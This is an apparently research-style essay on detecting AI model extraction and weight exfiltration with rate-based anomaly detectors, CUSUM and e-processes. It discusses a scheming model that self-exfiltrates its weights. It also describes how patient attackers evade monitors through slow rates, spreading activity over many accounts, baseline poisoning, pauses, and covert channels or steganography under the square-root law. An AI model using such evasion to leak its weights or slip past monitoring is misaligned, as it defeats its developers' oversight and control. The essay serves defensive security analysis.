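# Can rate-based anomaly detection catch patient adversaries who extract or exfiltrate AI models?

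## Two kinds of model theft and what a rate-based detector measures

Model theft is the copying of an AI model without its developer's permission. Many developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to the answers, so a thief must either collect enough answers to train an imitation or obtain the file that contains the model. Both routes involve volume, either of queries coming in or of data going out. Many defences therefore rely on a rate-based detector, an alarm that fires when a count per unit of time, or an average of such counts, departs from its usual level. A thief who works slowly is harder to detect this way, and how much harder depends on what the thief is after, where the thief is, and what the detector counts.

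### Copying answers and taking the file

Model extraction means copying what a model can do by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This training is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes this authorised use from covert distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. The student's capability depends partly on the number of outputs the thief can obtain and the computing power available for training. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy a "substitute model", the number of questions the thief can ask a "query budget", and how closely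 the copy matches the original "fidelity".

An extracted copy can be partial and still useful. A thief who wants a coding model can ask only coding questions. Copies distilled from answers alone also typically fall well short of the original model, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

Weight exfiltration, which means moving the model's own parameter files out of the developer's control, has no such shortfall. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, estimated that the files of frontier models take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expected them to grow. The files' size helps the defender, as does the fact that a company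 can gather them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which sits in code, conversations and people's heads.

This thief needs nearly all of the file if, as Brown and colleagues assume, a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. RAND is less sure, and warns that a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts" and use only some of them for any given piece of text.

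The difference affects how late an alarm can come and still be useful. If an alarm stops an extraction campaign halfway, the thief already has half the answers and can train on them. Stopping an exfiltration halfway may limit the company's loss to very little, if Brown and colleagues are right about partial copies.

Here, "extraction" means copying a model's abilities. RAND uses "model extraction" more narrowly, to mean working out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Its experts' opinions of how feasible that is ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access.

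### Three adversaries

The operator of a network of customer accounts works from outside the company and chooses the questions, the timing and the number of accounts. The operator sees the answers, refusals and any suspensions, but not the detector or other customers' traffic. The company sees every question and answer, but does not directly see which accounts belong together. This is the main advantage of a network, and it can be large. A White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* alleges the use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

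An intruder or insider starts with much closer access to the model's weights. In Brown and colleagues' threat model, the intruder has already broken into the server that runs the model and can read the weights, but cannot physically remove a storage drive, so the data must leave over the network. The defender inspects the format of all outgoing traffic and provides only as much bandwidth as the expected customers need. The intruder therefore has to hide the data inside ordinary-looking answers, and collects those answers through fake customer accounts. A single theft can thus produce both unusual accounts and unusual server output.

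An insider, unlike an intruder, has legitimate reasons to use the system and may know how the monitoring works. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, as a deterrent. It also advises companies that want protection from insiders and organised criminals to assume that attackers will have unexpected access and that some will have spent more time studying the system than its developers have. A defender who follows that advice cannot count on the detector's threshold staying secret.

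The remaining adversary is the model itself. A scheming model pursues its own aims while hiding this from its developers, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a rogue system that "self-exfiltrates" among its threats. Such a model controls the wording of the answers that leave the data centre, but it cannot read its own parameter file while answering a question unless somebody has given it a tool that can. How much it can see of the defences depends on its job, and a model used to maintain security software might see a good deal.

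Protection against an intruder does not necessarily cover this case. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, check answers by re-running the model on a trusted machine. They exclude cases where a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, because if the unaltered model would produce the leaking answer, the re-run produces it too and the two match.

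### What the detector counts

The simplest design is a fixed threshold. The detector counts the queries from one account in one day and raises an alarm if the count passes a set number. It needs no usage history, and customers can't shift the threshold through their own behavior. But the same threshold applies to a hobbyist and a software company, so it has to be set above the usage of the busiest honest customers. Any smaller account can then send many more queries than normal without raising an alarm.

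A moving average compares the mean of the last several counts with the usual level. If an account that normally sends 100 queries a day sends 400 one day, a fixed threshold of 300 triggers at once, but a seven-day moving average rises only to about 143. It reaches 400 only if the account keeps up the new pace for a week. The average responds more slowly, but it is steadier. If the daily counts are independent, a seven-day mean fluctuates about 2.6 times less than a single day's count (the square root of seven), so the alarm threshold can be set closer to the normal level to detect a smaller lasting change.

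An exponentially weighted average does much the same without a sharp cut-off. Each day the detector computes

new average = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × old average,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.1, the burst of 400 moves the average from 100 to 130, and its influence then fades by a tenth each day. A small λ gives a long memory and a slow reaction. The wait between the start of an attack and the alarm is the detection delay, and statisticians have studied how short it can be, for averages and for rivals such as CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a change over time.

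All of these designs need a unit to count over, and the natural choices are queries per account for extraction and bytes per server for exfiltration. RAND recommends alarms on sharp increases in throughput, jumps in the number of connections and anomalous amounts of queries. It would add these up across each user's sessions, and across all users in a given period, so that an attack through many fictitious accounts can show in the total. It also recommends looking at signals other than rates, such as the types of question customers ask and outputs that no human could read.

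They also need a baseline, which is a record of ordinary activity to compare new activity against. A company can set one by hand, but with many users it is more practical to learn it. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes an intrusion detector that does this, built by the research institute SRI International for the US Navy. For each user, it kept a running count of recent log entries, giving older entries less weight over minutes or hours. It divided the possible values of that count into 32 ranges and recorded how often the user had been in each. A new count scored higher if its range had been rarer. If that range and all the rarer ones together made up 5% of the user's history, the score was 1.96, and the maximum score was 4. The system squared the scores for its different measures, averaged them, and compared the result with a cut-off based on the user's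 past activity.

The detector also updated the history every day. The authors favoured a setting that halves the influence of old data every 30 days, so that the profile follows people as their work changes. This is exponential weighting again, applied to the detector's baseline. It keeps the detector from raising alarms for months after somebody changes jobs, but it also means that whatever a user does for long enough becomes part of the baseline.

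SRI's own *NIDES Training Course* (Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1994) acknowledged that a user could defeat the statistical approach by slowly moving to a new norm or slowly widening the normal range. It added that for insiders who misuse their privileges, abuse is the normal pattern.

### Forms of patience

A patient adversary can keep its rate of activity low, spread the activity over many accounts or machines, or raise the rate slowly, and each tactic is hard for a different part of the detector to handle.

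An adversary who works at a low rate can stay below a detection threshold, because the excess in any one day or week is small compared with ordinary variation. The defender can respond by accumulating evidence for longer. If the adversary spreads the activity across accounts or servers, no single one looks unusual, though the sum may. RAND proposes counting over larger groups, but the count then includes the legitimate variation of the whole group. An adversary can also increase activity slowly to shift a learned baseline, which is one form of what security researchers call baseline poisoning. Anderson and colleagues suggested comparing users with a profile of their group, testing for trends, and backing up the statistics with outright prohibitions. An adversary can combine all three tactics.

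Stealing a model slowly also has a disadvantage for the thief, because the model may be out of date and worth little by the time the theft is complete. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish fast exfiltration, which finishes before any human could intervene, from intermediate exfiltration, which takes days or weeks, and slow exfiltration, which takes months or years. They describe the thief's choice as either exceeding the detectable rate and facing the consequences, or staying below it and waiting.

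Brown and colleagues add a second disadvantage to taking longer. They assume the defender has a fixed chance of discovering the intruder each day, so every extra day makes failure more likely. I think that assumption suits some defences better than others.

A search for the intruder's software may well have about the same chance of success every day, but a rate-based alarm is less likely to fire the more slowly the data leave.

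### Alarms and caps

An alarm helps only if somebody responds in time, and the response to a fast theft comes too late however good the detector is. When a theft takes days or weeks, an incident team has time to act, provided the alarm has gone off and the team believes it.

An egress limit, which is a fixed cap on outgoing data, works without either condition and applies even if no one has noticed an attack. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND describes a sealed environment whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. A per-person cap does little if the number of people can grow, so RAND pairs it with a hard limit on the number of accounts that receive a quota.

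But a cap restricts honest users as much as thieves, which limits where a company can use one. Rinberg and colleagues note that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres to serve customers. A cap on a customer-facing server can't be lower than that traffic. Caps are even less suited to stopping extraction, because they would have to restrict the model's outputs, which are the product. A company can limit queries per account, but a network of attackers can open more accounts.

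### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

Suppose a company has a million customer accounts and a detector that wrongly flags an honest account in only 0.1% of weeks. The company would get about 1,000 false alarms a week, even though each honest customer would be flagged only about once in nineteen years.

Suppose 100 of the accounts belong to an extraction network and, optimistically, that the detector catches all of them in the same week. The security team then has about 1,100 alarms, and one in eleven is real. If the detector catches only half of the network, the share drops to about one in twenty-one. One in eleven is therefore the highest share that better sensitivity alone can achieve. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the share to one in two if the detector still caught all 100 accounts.

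When attacks are rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness, as Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are related to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 per record for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real. The general point holds even though Axelsson assumed these frequencies rather than measured them, and even though a detector that accumulates evidence over time can do better than the calculation suggests, since it judges each record separately.

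Axelsson expected that security staff who see mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if they had time to investigate each one. Javitz and Valdes had already tied alert levels to the number of false leads that staff can pursue, and gave three false alerts a day as an example. The imagined company above has more than 140 a day. Suspending accounts automatically would spare the staff this work, but it would also cut off honest customers. Investigating an alert doesn't always show whether a customer is stealing a model, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, every common method of adversarial distillation also has benign uses. A customer who sends thousands of hard questions and asks for the reasoning may be building a rival model or grading exam answers.

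Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets a patient adversary take more without being detected. This tradeoff is much harder for accounts than for servers. The same 0.1% weekly rate that gives 1,000 false alarms a week across a million accounts gives only one across 1,000 servers, which a team can investigate properly. A company can therefore set a far more sensitive alarm on outgoing data than on customer queries.

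## How quickly theory says a small change in rate can be detected

A company watching its outgoing data has much the same problem as a factory that fills bottles. The measurements vary from day to day, which makes a small lasting change hard to detect. Statisticians began working on this problem for quality control in the 1920s. Their work grew into change-point detection, the statistical theory of noticing, as data arrive, that their distribution has changed. The theory predicts fairly exactly how long a detector needs to tell a small change from chance.

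### From single measurements to accumulated evidence

Walter Shewhart's control chart of 1924 compares each new measurement with fixed limits on either side of the usual level. Few methods detect sudden large changes better. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that no rule with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to catch a change at the moment it happens. But the chart uses only the latest measurement, so ten days in a row slightly above normal count as no stronger evidence of a change than one.

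The exponentially weighted average, which Roberts proposed in 1959, carries earlier measurements forward with shrinking weights. Five years before that, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge had published another solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It needs two descriptions of the data: f₀, the distribution of a day's measurement when all is normal, and f₁, the distribution during an attack. Each day the detector computes

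Zₙ = log [ f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ) ]

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0.

Here Xₙ is the measurement on day n, and the logarithm is natural. Zₙ is the evidence from that day alone. It is positive if the measurement is more probable under attack than in normal operation, and negative if it is less probable. Wₙ is the running total, and the detector raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold, a.

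The reset to zero is important because Z is negative on average on normal days. Without the reset, the total would fall further every week, and an attack would have to make up the whole deficit before it could be detected.

Suppose the measurements follow a normal distribution, Xₙ is the number of standard deviations a measurement is above the usual level, and an attack raises the mean by δ standard deviations. The evidence then simplifies to Zₙ = δ(Xₙ − δ/2). To look for a shift of one standard deviation, the detector subtracts 0.5 from each measurement and adds up the results.

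*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses a simulated series in which the mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth measurement. The next six values are 1.2, 0.5, 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. A CUSUM that is at zero just before these values moves to 0.7, 0.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.6 and 5.1, so with a threshold of 5 it raises an alarm at the sixth measurement after the change. A Shewhart chart with a similar false-alarm rate raises no alarm after the change, because none of the nine values reaches its limits, which are 3.09 standard deviations from the usual level.

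### Run length and delay

A lower threshold would have caught the change sooner but raised more false alarms. Xie and colleagues show this in a simulated series where a much smaller shift, of 0.1 standard deviations, begins at the 500th measurement. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detects the shift 60 measurements after it begins, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at the 112th measurement, long before the shift.

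The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean time between them when nothing is wrong. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that, for CUSUM and related detectors with high thresholds, the waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. A detector with an average run length of 1,000 days therefore has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days, and a company that runs such a detector on each of 1,000 servers should expect about one false alarm a day.

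Detection delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the attack starts and on the data just before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, point out that no detector has the smallest average delay for every possible starting date. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, got around this by judging each detector on its worst-case delay, which is its average delay when the starting date and the preceding data are least favourable to it. The best detector is the one with the smallest worst-case delay among all detectors whose average run length is at least some chosen value γ.

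For CUSUM, the worst case is an attack that starts when the running total is at zero. Judging by the worst case makes sense in security because the thief chooses when to begin. But Lorden's problem assumes that the distribution of the attacked data stays fixed, which leaves out attackers who adapt to the detector.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is the best detector in this sense as the run length grows very large. Moustakides (1986) later proved, in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any detector for every required run length, provided its threshold is set to give exactly that run length.

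If a defender knows what normal and attacked data look like, no other calculation on the same counts can give a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. To do better, the defender has to measure something that shows the attack more clearly. Lorden's worst-case criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable data before the change. In 1985 Pollak proposed a milder criterion that averages over those data instead. Under Pollak's criterion, versions of a rival procedure called Shiryaev–Roberts that begin from a specially chosen starting value come extremely close to the best possible delay when the run length is large. To a first approximation, though, CUSUM has the best possible delay under both criteria.

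### Why the delay is a logarithm divided by a relative entropy

How long that delay is depends on two quantities, the run length γ and the relative entropy between attacked and normal data. Relative entropy is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and its definition is

I = ∫ f₁(x) log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] dx.

This is the average value of Z on a day when the attack is under way. If attacked days look almost like normal ones, I is close to zero and each day adds little evidence.

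Bartroff and Tartakovsky, following Lorden, begin the argument for the delay formula with a simpler detector, which adds up Z from one particular day onward and never resets. The exponential of its total is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the data so far under attack divided by their probability in normal operation. In normal operation, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games. The average fortune stays at one coin however long the gambler plays, so large fortunes are rare. The chance that the ratio *ever* reaches γ in normal operation is at most 1/γ.

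CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new detector of this kind every day and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold. With a threshold of log γ, each detector has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever giving a false alarm, which suggests that about γ detectors will have to start before one gives a false alarm. Lorden proved that the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ days, even though the detectors share most of their data.

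Once an attack begins, the total rises by I a day on average. Starting from zero, it needs about log γ / I days to reach the threshold:

detection delay ≈ log γ / I.

The remaining step is to show that no other detector can be much faster. Lorden's own proof is difficult, but *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a version whose idea is easy to follow. The paper cuts time into blocks slightly shorter than log γ / I. A detector with a run length of γ must have some block in which a false alarm is very unlikely. An attack that fills just that block raises the chance of an alarm only a little, because the data have too little time to diverge much from normal, so the detector probably misses the attack until the block is over. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution. Even if the defender knows only that the data lie within a fixed range, the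 minimum delay still grows with log γ.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so reducing false alarms adds little delay. Going from one false alarm per account every 1,000 days to one every million days only doubles it. A company with a million customer accounts could therefore get its false alarms down to about one a day, if it can wait twice as long and its model of normal behaviour is accurate. This trade-off is much better than that of a detector that judges each week separately.

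The delay is more sensitive to the relative entropy, I. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. Even against the best possible detector, a thief who halves the shift can therefore get twice as much excess traffic out before the alarm, but needs four times as long to do it.

### A defender sizing a detector

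If a server's daily outgoing traffic follows a normal distribution and the defender accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days on average, the formula divides the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, by I. For an attack that adds one standard deviation to the daily traffic, I is 0.5 and the delay is about 14 days. For half a standard deviation, I is 0.125 and the delay is about 55 days. For a tenth of a standard deviation, I is 0.005 and the delay is about 1,380 days, or nearly four years.

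These figures are first-order approximations, which become accurate only as the run length grows very large. A run length of 1,000 days is not large when each day adds so little evidence. The last figure can't be right, because extra traffic can only bring an alarm forward, and this detector raises an alarm every 1,000 days on average even with no attack. A finer approximation, which treats the running total as a continuous random walk with a steady drift, puts that delay at about 240 days.

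The formula's error is smaller for larger shifts. Lucas and Saccucci computed the delays of exponentially weighted averages tuned for each size of shift. At a run length of 1,000, the best of them took an average of 11.7 measurements to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 34.3 to detect a shift of half of one. The formula somewhat overestimates the delay at one standard deviation, clearly overestimates it at a half, and is useless as a forecast at a tenth. It is still right that delays grow steeply as the shift shrinks. Even by the finer approximation, the wait grows from a week and a half for a shift of one standard deviation to eight months for a tenth of one.

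The defender can detect a leak sooner by reducing the server's ordinary variation, which the standard deviation measures. If the standard deviation is 10% of mean traffic, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is 1% of mean traffic. If the defender can halve the variation, for instance by subtracting the predictable difference between weekdays and weekends, the same leak becomes a shift of twice as many standard deviations, and the first-order delay falls to a quarter. In this example, that helps far more than any change of threshold.

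### What a short average loses

Many deployed alarms use a moving average over a fixed window instead of CUSUM, which limits how small a shift they can reliably detect, however long they run. Averaging 50 independent measurements shrinks the random variation by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50), to 0.14 standard deviations. A lasting shift of 0.2 standard deviations then moves the average by only 1.4 times its own random variation, and an alarm set that low would go off constantly. After another 50 measurements, the window has replaced all its old values, so the evidence is no stronger than before. The score of a CUSUM tuned to the same shift rises by an average of 0.02 per measurement, reaching about 1 after 50 measurements and 7 after 350.

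*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison on simulated data. The moving window held 50 measurements, and the change came after 1,000. The window quickly detected a rise in the mean of one standard deviation. It missed a rise of 0.2 standard deviations throughout the remaining 1,000 measurements, while a version of Page's method that checks all window lengths detected it. A plain running sum over the whole history, with no reset, did badly when 8,000 more normal measurements came before the change, because they diluted the signal.

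An exponentially weighted average can have as long a memory as the defender likes. With λ, the weight on the newest measurement, set to 1 it is simply a Shewhart chart. Lucas and Saccucci calculated its average delays for a wide range of settings, all with a run length of 500 measurements:

| Shift (standard deviations) | No memory (λ = 1) | Medium memory (λ = 0.25) | Long memory (λ = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
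| 0.25 | 374 | 170 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48 | 29 |
| 1 | 55 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

A long memory cuts the delay by almost 80% for the smallest shift but nearly doubles it for a shift of three standard deviations, though only from about two measurements to four. To catch both fast and slow thefts, a defender can combine a long-memory average with Shewhart limits. Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting these limits at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations so that they add few false alarms.

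They also compared a weighted average with a CUSUM of almost identical run length, both designed for a shift of one standard deviation. The average took 10.1 measurements to detect such a shift and the CUSUM took 10.4. For a shift of half a standard deviation, they took 33.3 and 38.0. The average can be slightly faster because these delays start from a fresh detector instead of Lorden's worst case, and because neither detector was tuned for the smaller shift. Lucas and Saccucci concluded that the two differ little in practice. So a company that already uses weighted averages has little reason to replace them with CUSUM, but it does have good reason to check how long the averages' memory is.

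### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM is optimal only if the defender knows f₁, but the defender does not know the thief's rate in advance. If the detector is tuned to detect a shift of δ and the true shift is smaller than δ/2, the average of δ(X − δ/2) is negative even during the attack. The total then keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm goes off only by chance. Romano and colleagues warn that Page's method can have almost no power against changes less than half the size it is tuned for.

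One remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio. At each step the detector searches all possible starting dates and sizes of change for the combination that best fits the data, then compares its likelihood with that of no change. Lorden analysed such a detector in the 1971 paper, for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal. It needs a slightly higher threshold, because searching over many sizes makes false alarms more likely. To first order, though, its delay is still log γ / I, where I is now calculated for the change that actually occurred, so the defender loses little by not knowing the size. A mixture detector does much the same by averaging the likelihood ratio over possible sizes, weighted by how plausible the defender considers each one.

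Watching for shifts of many sizes at once used to take too much computing time. CUSUM stores a single number, but a generalised likelihood ratio usually has to go back over past data at every step, which takes more work as the record grows. Defenders could search only recent data, but that brings back the weakness of a short window unless the window is long enough for the chosen run length. Romano and colleagues found a faster, exact method for detecting shifts in the mean of normally distributed data. Their algorithm, FOCuS, runs Page's method for all sizes of shift at once, which they show is equivalent to using all window lengths at once. It saves work by discarding possible start times for the shift that can no longer give the best fit. Processing the millionth measurement takes about as much work as evaluating 15 quadratic expressions, and an ordinary personal computer can process a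 million measurements in under a second. Computing time is therefore no longer much of a reason to watch for only one size of shift.

A detector designed for shifts of all sizes avoids the extra delay caused by guessing the size wrong, but small shifts still take a long time to detect because the relative entropy limits how fast evidence can build up.

### Sequential tests and e-processes

Change-point detection assumes a normal period before the attack. That assumption fits a server that ran normally until someone broke in. It fits a customer account less well if the thief opened the account to steal the model, because such an account has no normal period to compare with. Abraham Wald's older method, published in the 1940s, may be better for such accounts.

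Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses, for example that an account behaves like an honest customer's or like part of an extraction network. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as CUSUM but has two thresholds, one above zero and one below. The test stops when the total crosses either threshold, and which one it crosses determines the verdict. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. CUSUM replaces the lower threshold with a reset to zero, so it keeps monitoring an account and never concludes that it is honest.

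A detector with an average run length of 1,000 days, meaning that it raises a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, is certain to raise one eventually. With an e-process, a running measure of evidence, the defender can check at any time and still keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a limit chosen in advance.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use a form that is easy to work through. Take some event that happens on at most a share q of normal days. The evidence starts at 1, and each day the detector multiplies it by

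1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here λ is the size of a bet that the event will happen, and the detector must fix it before the day's result is in. With q at 10% and λ at 2, an event multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a day without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the event really does happen on 10% of days, these average out to exactly 1, so the game is fair. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, over any length of time. This is the same gambling argument that gave CUSUM its threshold.

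If an attack raises the frequency of the event from 10% to 30% of days, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.15 a day and reaches log 100, about 4.6, after roughly 30 days. That growth rate is close to the relative entropy between the two frequencies, which is the fastest that any bet could achieve. The e-process is therefore subject to the same limit on speed. Its advantages are its guarantee against false alarms and how little it assumes, since the defender needs only an upper limit on how often the event happens in normal operation.

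The lifetime guarantee can delay detection. CUSUM's statistic is at zero or higher when an attack begins, but an e-process that has lost bets through a long quiet period starts well below 1 and has to recover those losses before it can raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reduce this problem by betting only when the estimated frequency of the event is above its normal limit. Restarting the process regularly also helps, but that turns it back into a change detector without the lifetime guarantee.

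### What the theory assumes about traffic

The delay formula assumes that the change persists, that observations are independent, and that the defender knows a stable baseline. Traffic at an AI company doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions.

The assumption that a change persists causes the least trouble in ordinary operation. Stealing many terabytes at a low rate takes a long time, and CUSUM is good at detecting small changes that last. But a theft may end before enough evidence has built up, and the running total can fall back if the intruder pauses. The theory allows for temporary changes, but its simplest results don't apply to them. Attackers who know how the detector works can deliberately exploit this by pausing or stopping early.

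The assumption that days are independent is more doubtful. Busy days at a customer's company tend to follow one another, because a project or product launch lasts for weeks. In a CUSUM, such runs look like a small lasting shift. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* reports the same problem in manufacturing, where correlated data increase false alarms. The defender can correct for this by comparing each day with a forecast based on the previous days, and Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that does so and remains optimal to first order. Even with this correction, detection is slower than it would be with independent data. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next day on average, each day provides a third as much evidence, and the delay triples.

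The baseline is the hardest of the three, at least for small shifts. Estimating the normal mean from 100 independent days leaves an error of about 0.1 standard deviations, as large as the smallest shift in the worked example, and a full year still leaves an error of about 0.05. A defender who wants to detect a shift of 0.1 reliably therefore needs years of data from a period when nothing important changed. Romano and colleagues consider it reasonable in many applications to treat the normal mean as known, because there is plenty of earlier data to estimate it from, but few AI companies have had even one such year. They release new models, customers move between them, and total demand grows. Each of these can cause a lasting change unrelated to theft, and a CUSUM will detect it just as efficiently. Updating the baseline continually would reduce these alarms, but it would also leave the detector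 open to baseline poisoning.

Counting something that depends less on demand avoids part of this problem. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replay answers on a trusted server and measure how often the replayed answers differ suspiciously from the originals. That frequency need not rise when customers send more questions, but the researchers caution that a change in the mix of prompts or in the serving software may require recalibration.

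## What theory and tests outside AI show about attackers who know the detector

The delay formula treats an attack as a fixed change. A thief who knows how the detector works will choose a change that is hard to notice. Researchers who study hidden messages have worked on this problem for decades. They have proved one limit on patient attackers and another on detectors. Which limit applies depends on how well the attacker can imitate normal activity.

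### The square-root law

Steganography is hiding a message in innocent-looking data, such as the pixels of a photograph. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2007) considers a criminal who hides information in a large collection of pictures. The police have software that estimates how much hidden data a picture contains, but its errors are too large to prove anything from one picture. Ker found that if the police combine the estimates for the whole collection, the amount the criminal can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of pictures, so four times as many pictures can safely hide only twice as much.

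Random variations partly cancel in a sum. If each day's traffic varies independently, the total for 100 days varies only ten times as much as a single day's. A thief is hard to detect if the total haul is well below that variation and easy to detect if it is well above. Over 10,000 days, the total varies 100 times as much as a single day's, so the thief can hide ten times as much as over 100 days. But this takes 100 times as much traffic, so the hidden share must shrink as the period grows. This agrees with the delay formula, under which halving the rate doubles the haul and quadruples the time.

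Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved the law for radio. A sender transmits to a receiver while a watcher listens and tries to decide whether there is a message. Let α be the chance that the watcher raises an alarm when the sender is silent, and β the chance that the watcher misses a real message. Guessing without listening gives α + β = 1, so a sum close to 1 means that listening hardly helps. Over n readings, the sender can deliver on the order of √n bits while keeping α + β as close to 1 as desired. If the sender tries to deliver more than that order, then as n grows, either the watcher becomes almost certain to detect the message or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

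The proof rests on relative entropy again. For the best possible test, α + β = 1 − V, where V measures how much the distribution of the readings with a message differs from the distribution without one. V is at most

√(n D / 2),

where D is the relative entropy for a single reading. When the signal is weak, D is roughly proportional to the square of its power, so the whole expression is proportional to the power times √n. To keep it small as n grows, the sender has to cut the power in proportion to 1/√n. The length of the message is roughly proportional to n times the power, which leaves √n.

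Ker tested pooled detection on digital images, with tens of millions of simulated attempts against a common hiding method. It was very reliable even when the hidden data took up a tiny proportion of the available space, but its reliability depended on the pooling method. The software's errors were occasionally enormous, and an average of such errors can settle more slowly than the square root predicts. Counting the images with an estimate above zero avoids this, because an enormous error counts the same as a small one. But the count also ignores the size of real signals, so it does worst against a criminal who fills a few images completely. A company that averages traffic across customers has a similar problem, since a few very large customers can dominate the average. It could count mildly unusual accounts and keep a separate alarm for extreme ones.

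### What the law assumes

Bash and colleagues assume that the watcher always receives some noise, which varies independently from one reading to the next. The watcher knows the distribution of this noise and listens without interfering. The sender and receiver share a secret code, and the sender knows a lower limit on the watcher's noise. As in most work of this kind, the watcher knows when a message would begin.

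An intruder who controls both ends of a leak can easily arrange a secret code, but the defender may not know what normal traffic looks like, and without that knowledge the law can fail. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that a sender can keep up a steady hidden rate if the watcher is unsure how strong the ordinary noise is. Suppose the normal level of a server's traffic could lie anywhere in a band 2% wide, and the defender cannot find out where. A leak that fits inside the band then stays hidden however long the defender watches, and the total leaked grows in proportion to time.

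In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) prove square-root scaling under another condition, that no mixture of active signals reproduces what the watcher sees when the sender is silent. If some mixture does reproduce it, the sender can be active all the time without giving the watcher any evidence.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking results about how much can be hidden "with a pinch of salt". In some models of steganography, that amount grows slightly faster than the square root of the traffic, and in others it grows in proportion to the traffic. The difference seems to come from researchers disagreeing about which hiding methods are realistic.

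### Perfect imitation

If an attacker's activity has exactly the same distribution as normal use, the relative entropy is zero and no test can do better than guessing. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that an attacker can in principle come close to this by hiding messages in a way that no efficient test can detect. The sender draws many ordinary messages from the normal supply and uses a secret key to select which ones to send, unaltered, so that the selection carries the hidden message. To anyone without the key, the selected messages look like any other sample of normal traffic.

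The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the sender can draw independent samples of normal communication at will, and can go back to an earlier point and draw again. Hopper and colleagues call this second assumption the weakest point of their constructions. A person may not be able to write many independent versions of the same email, and a real warden would exploit that. In the later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove that secure steganography is impossible without some ability to sample normal traffic.

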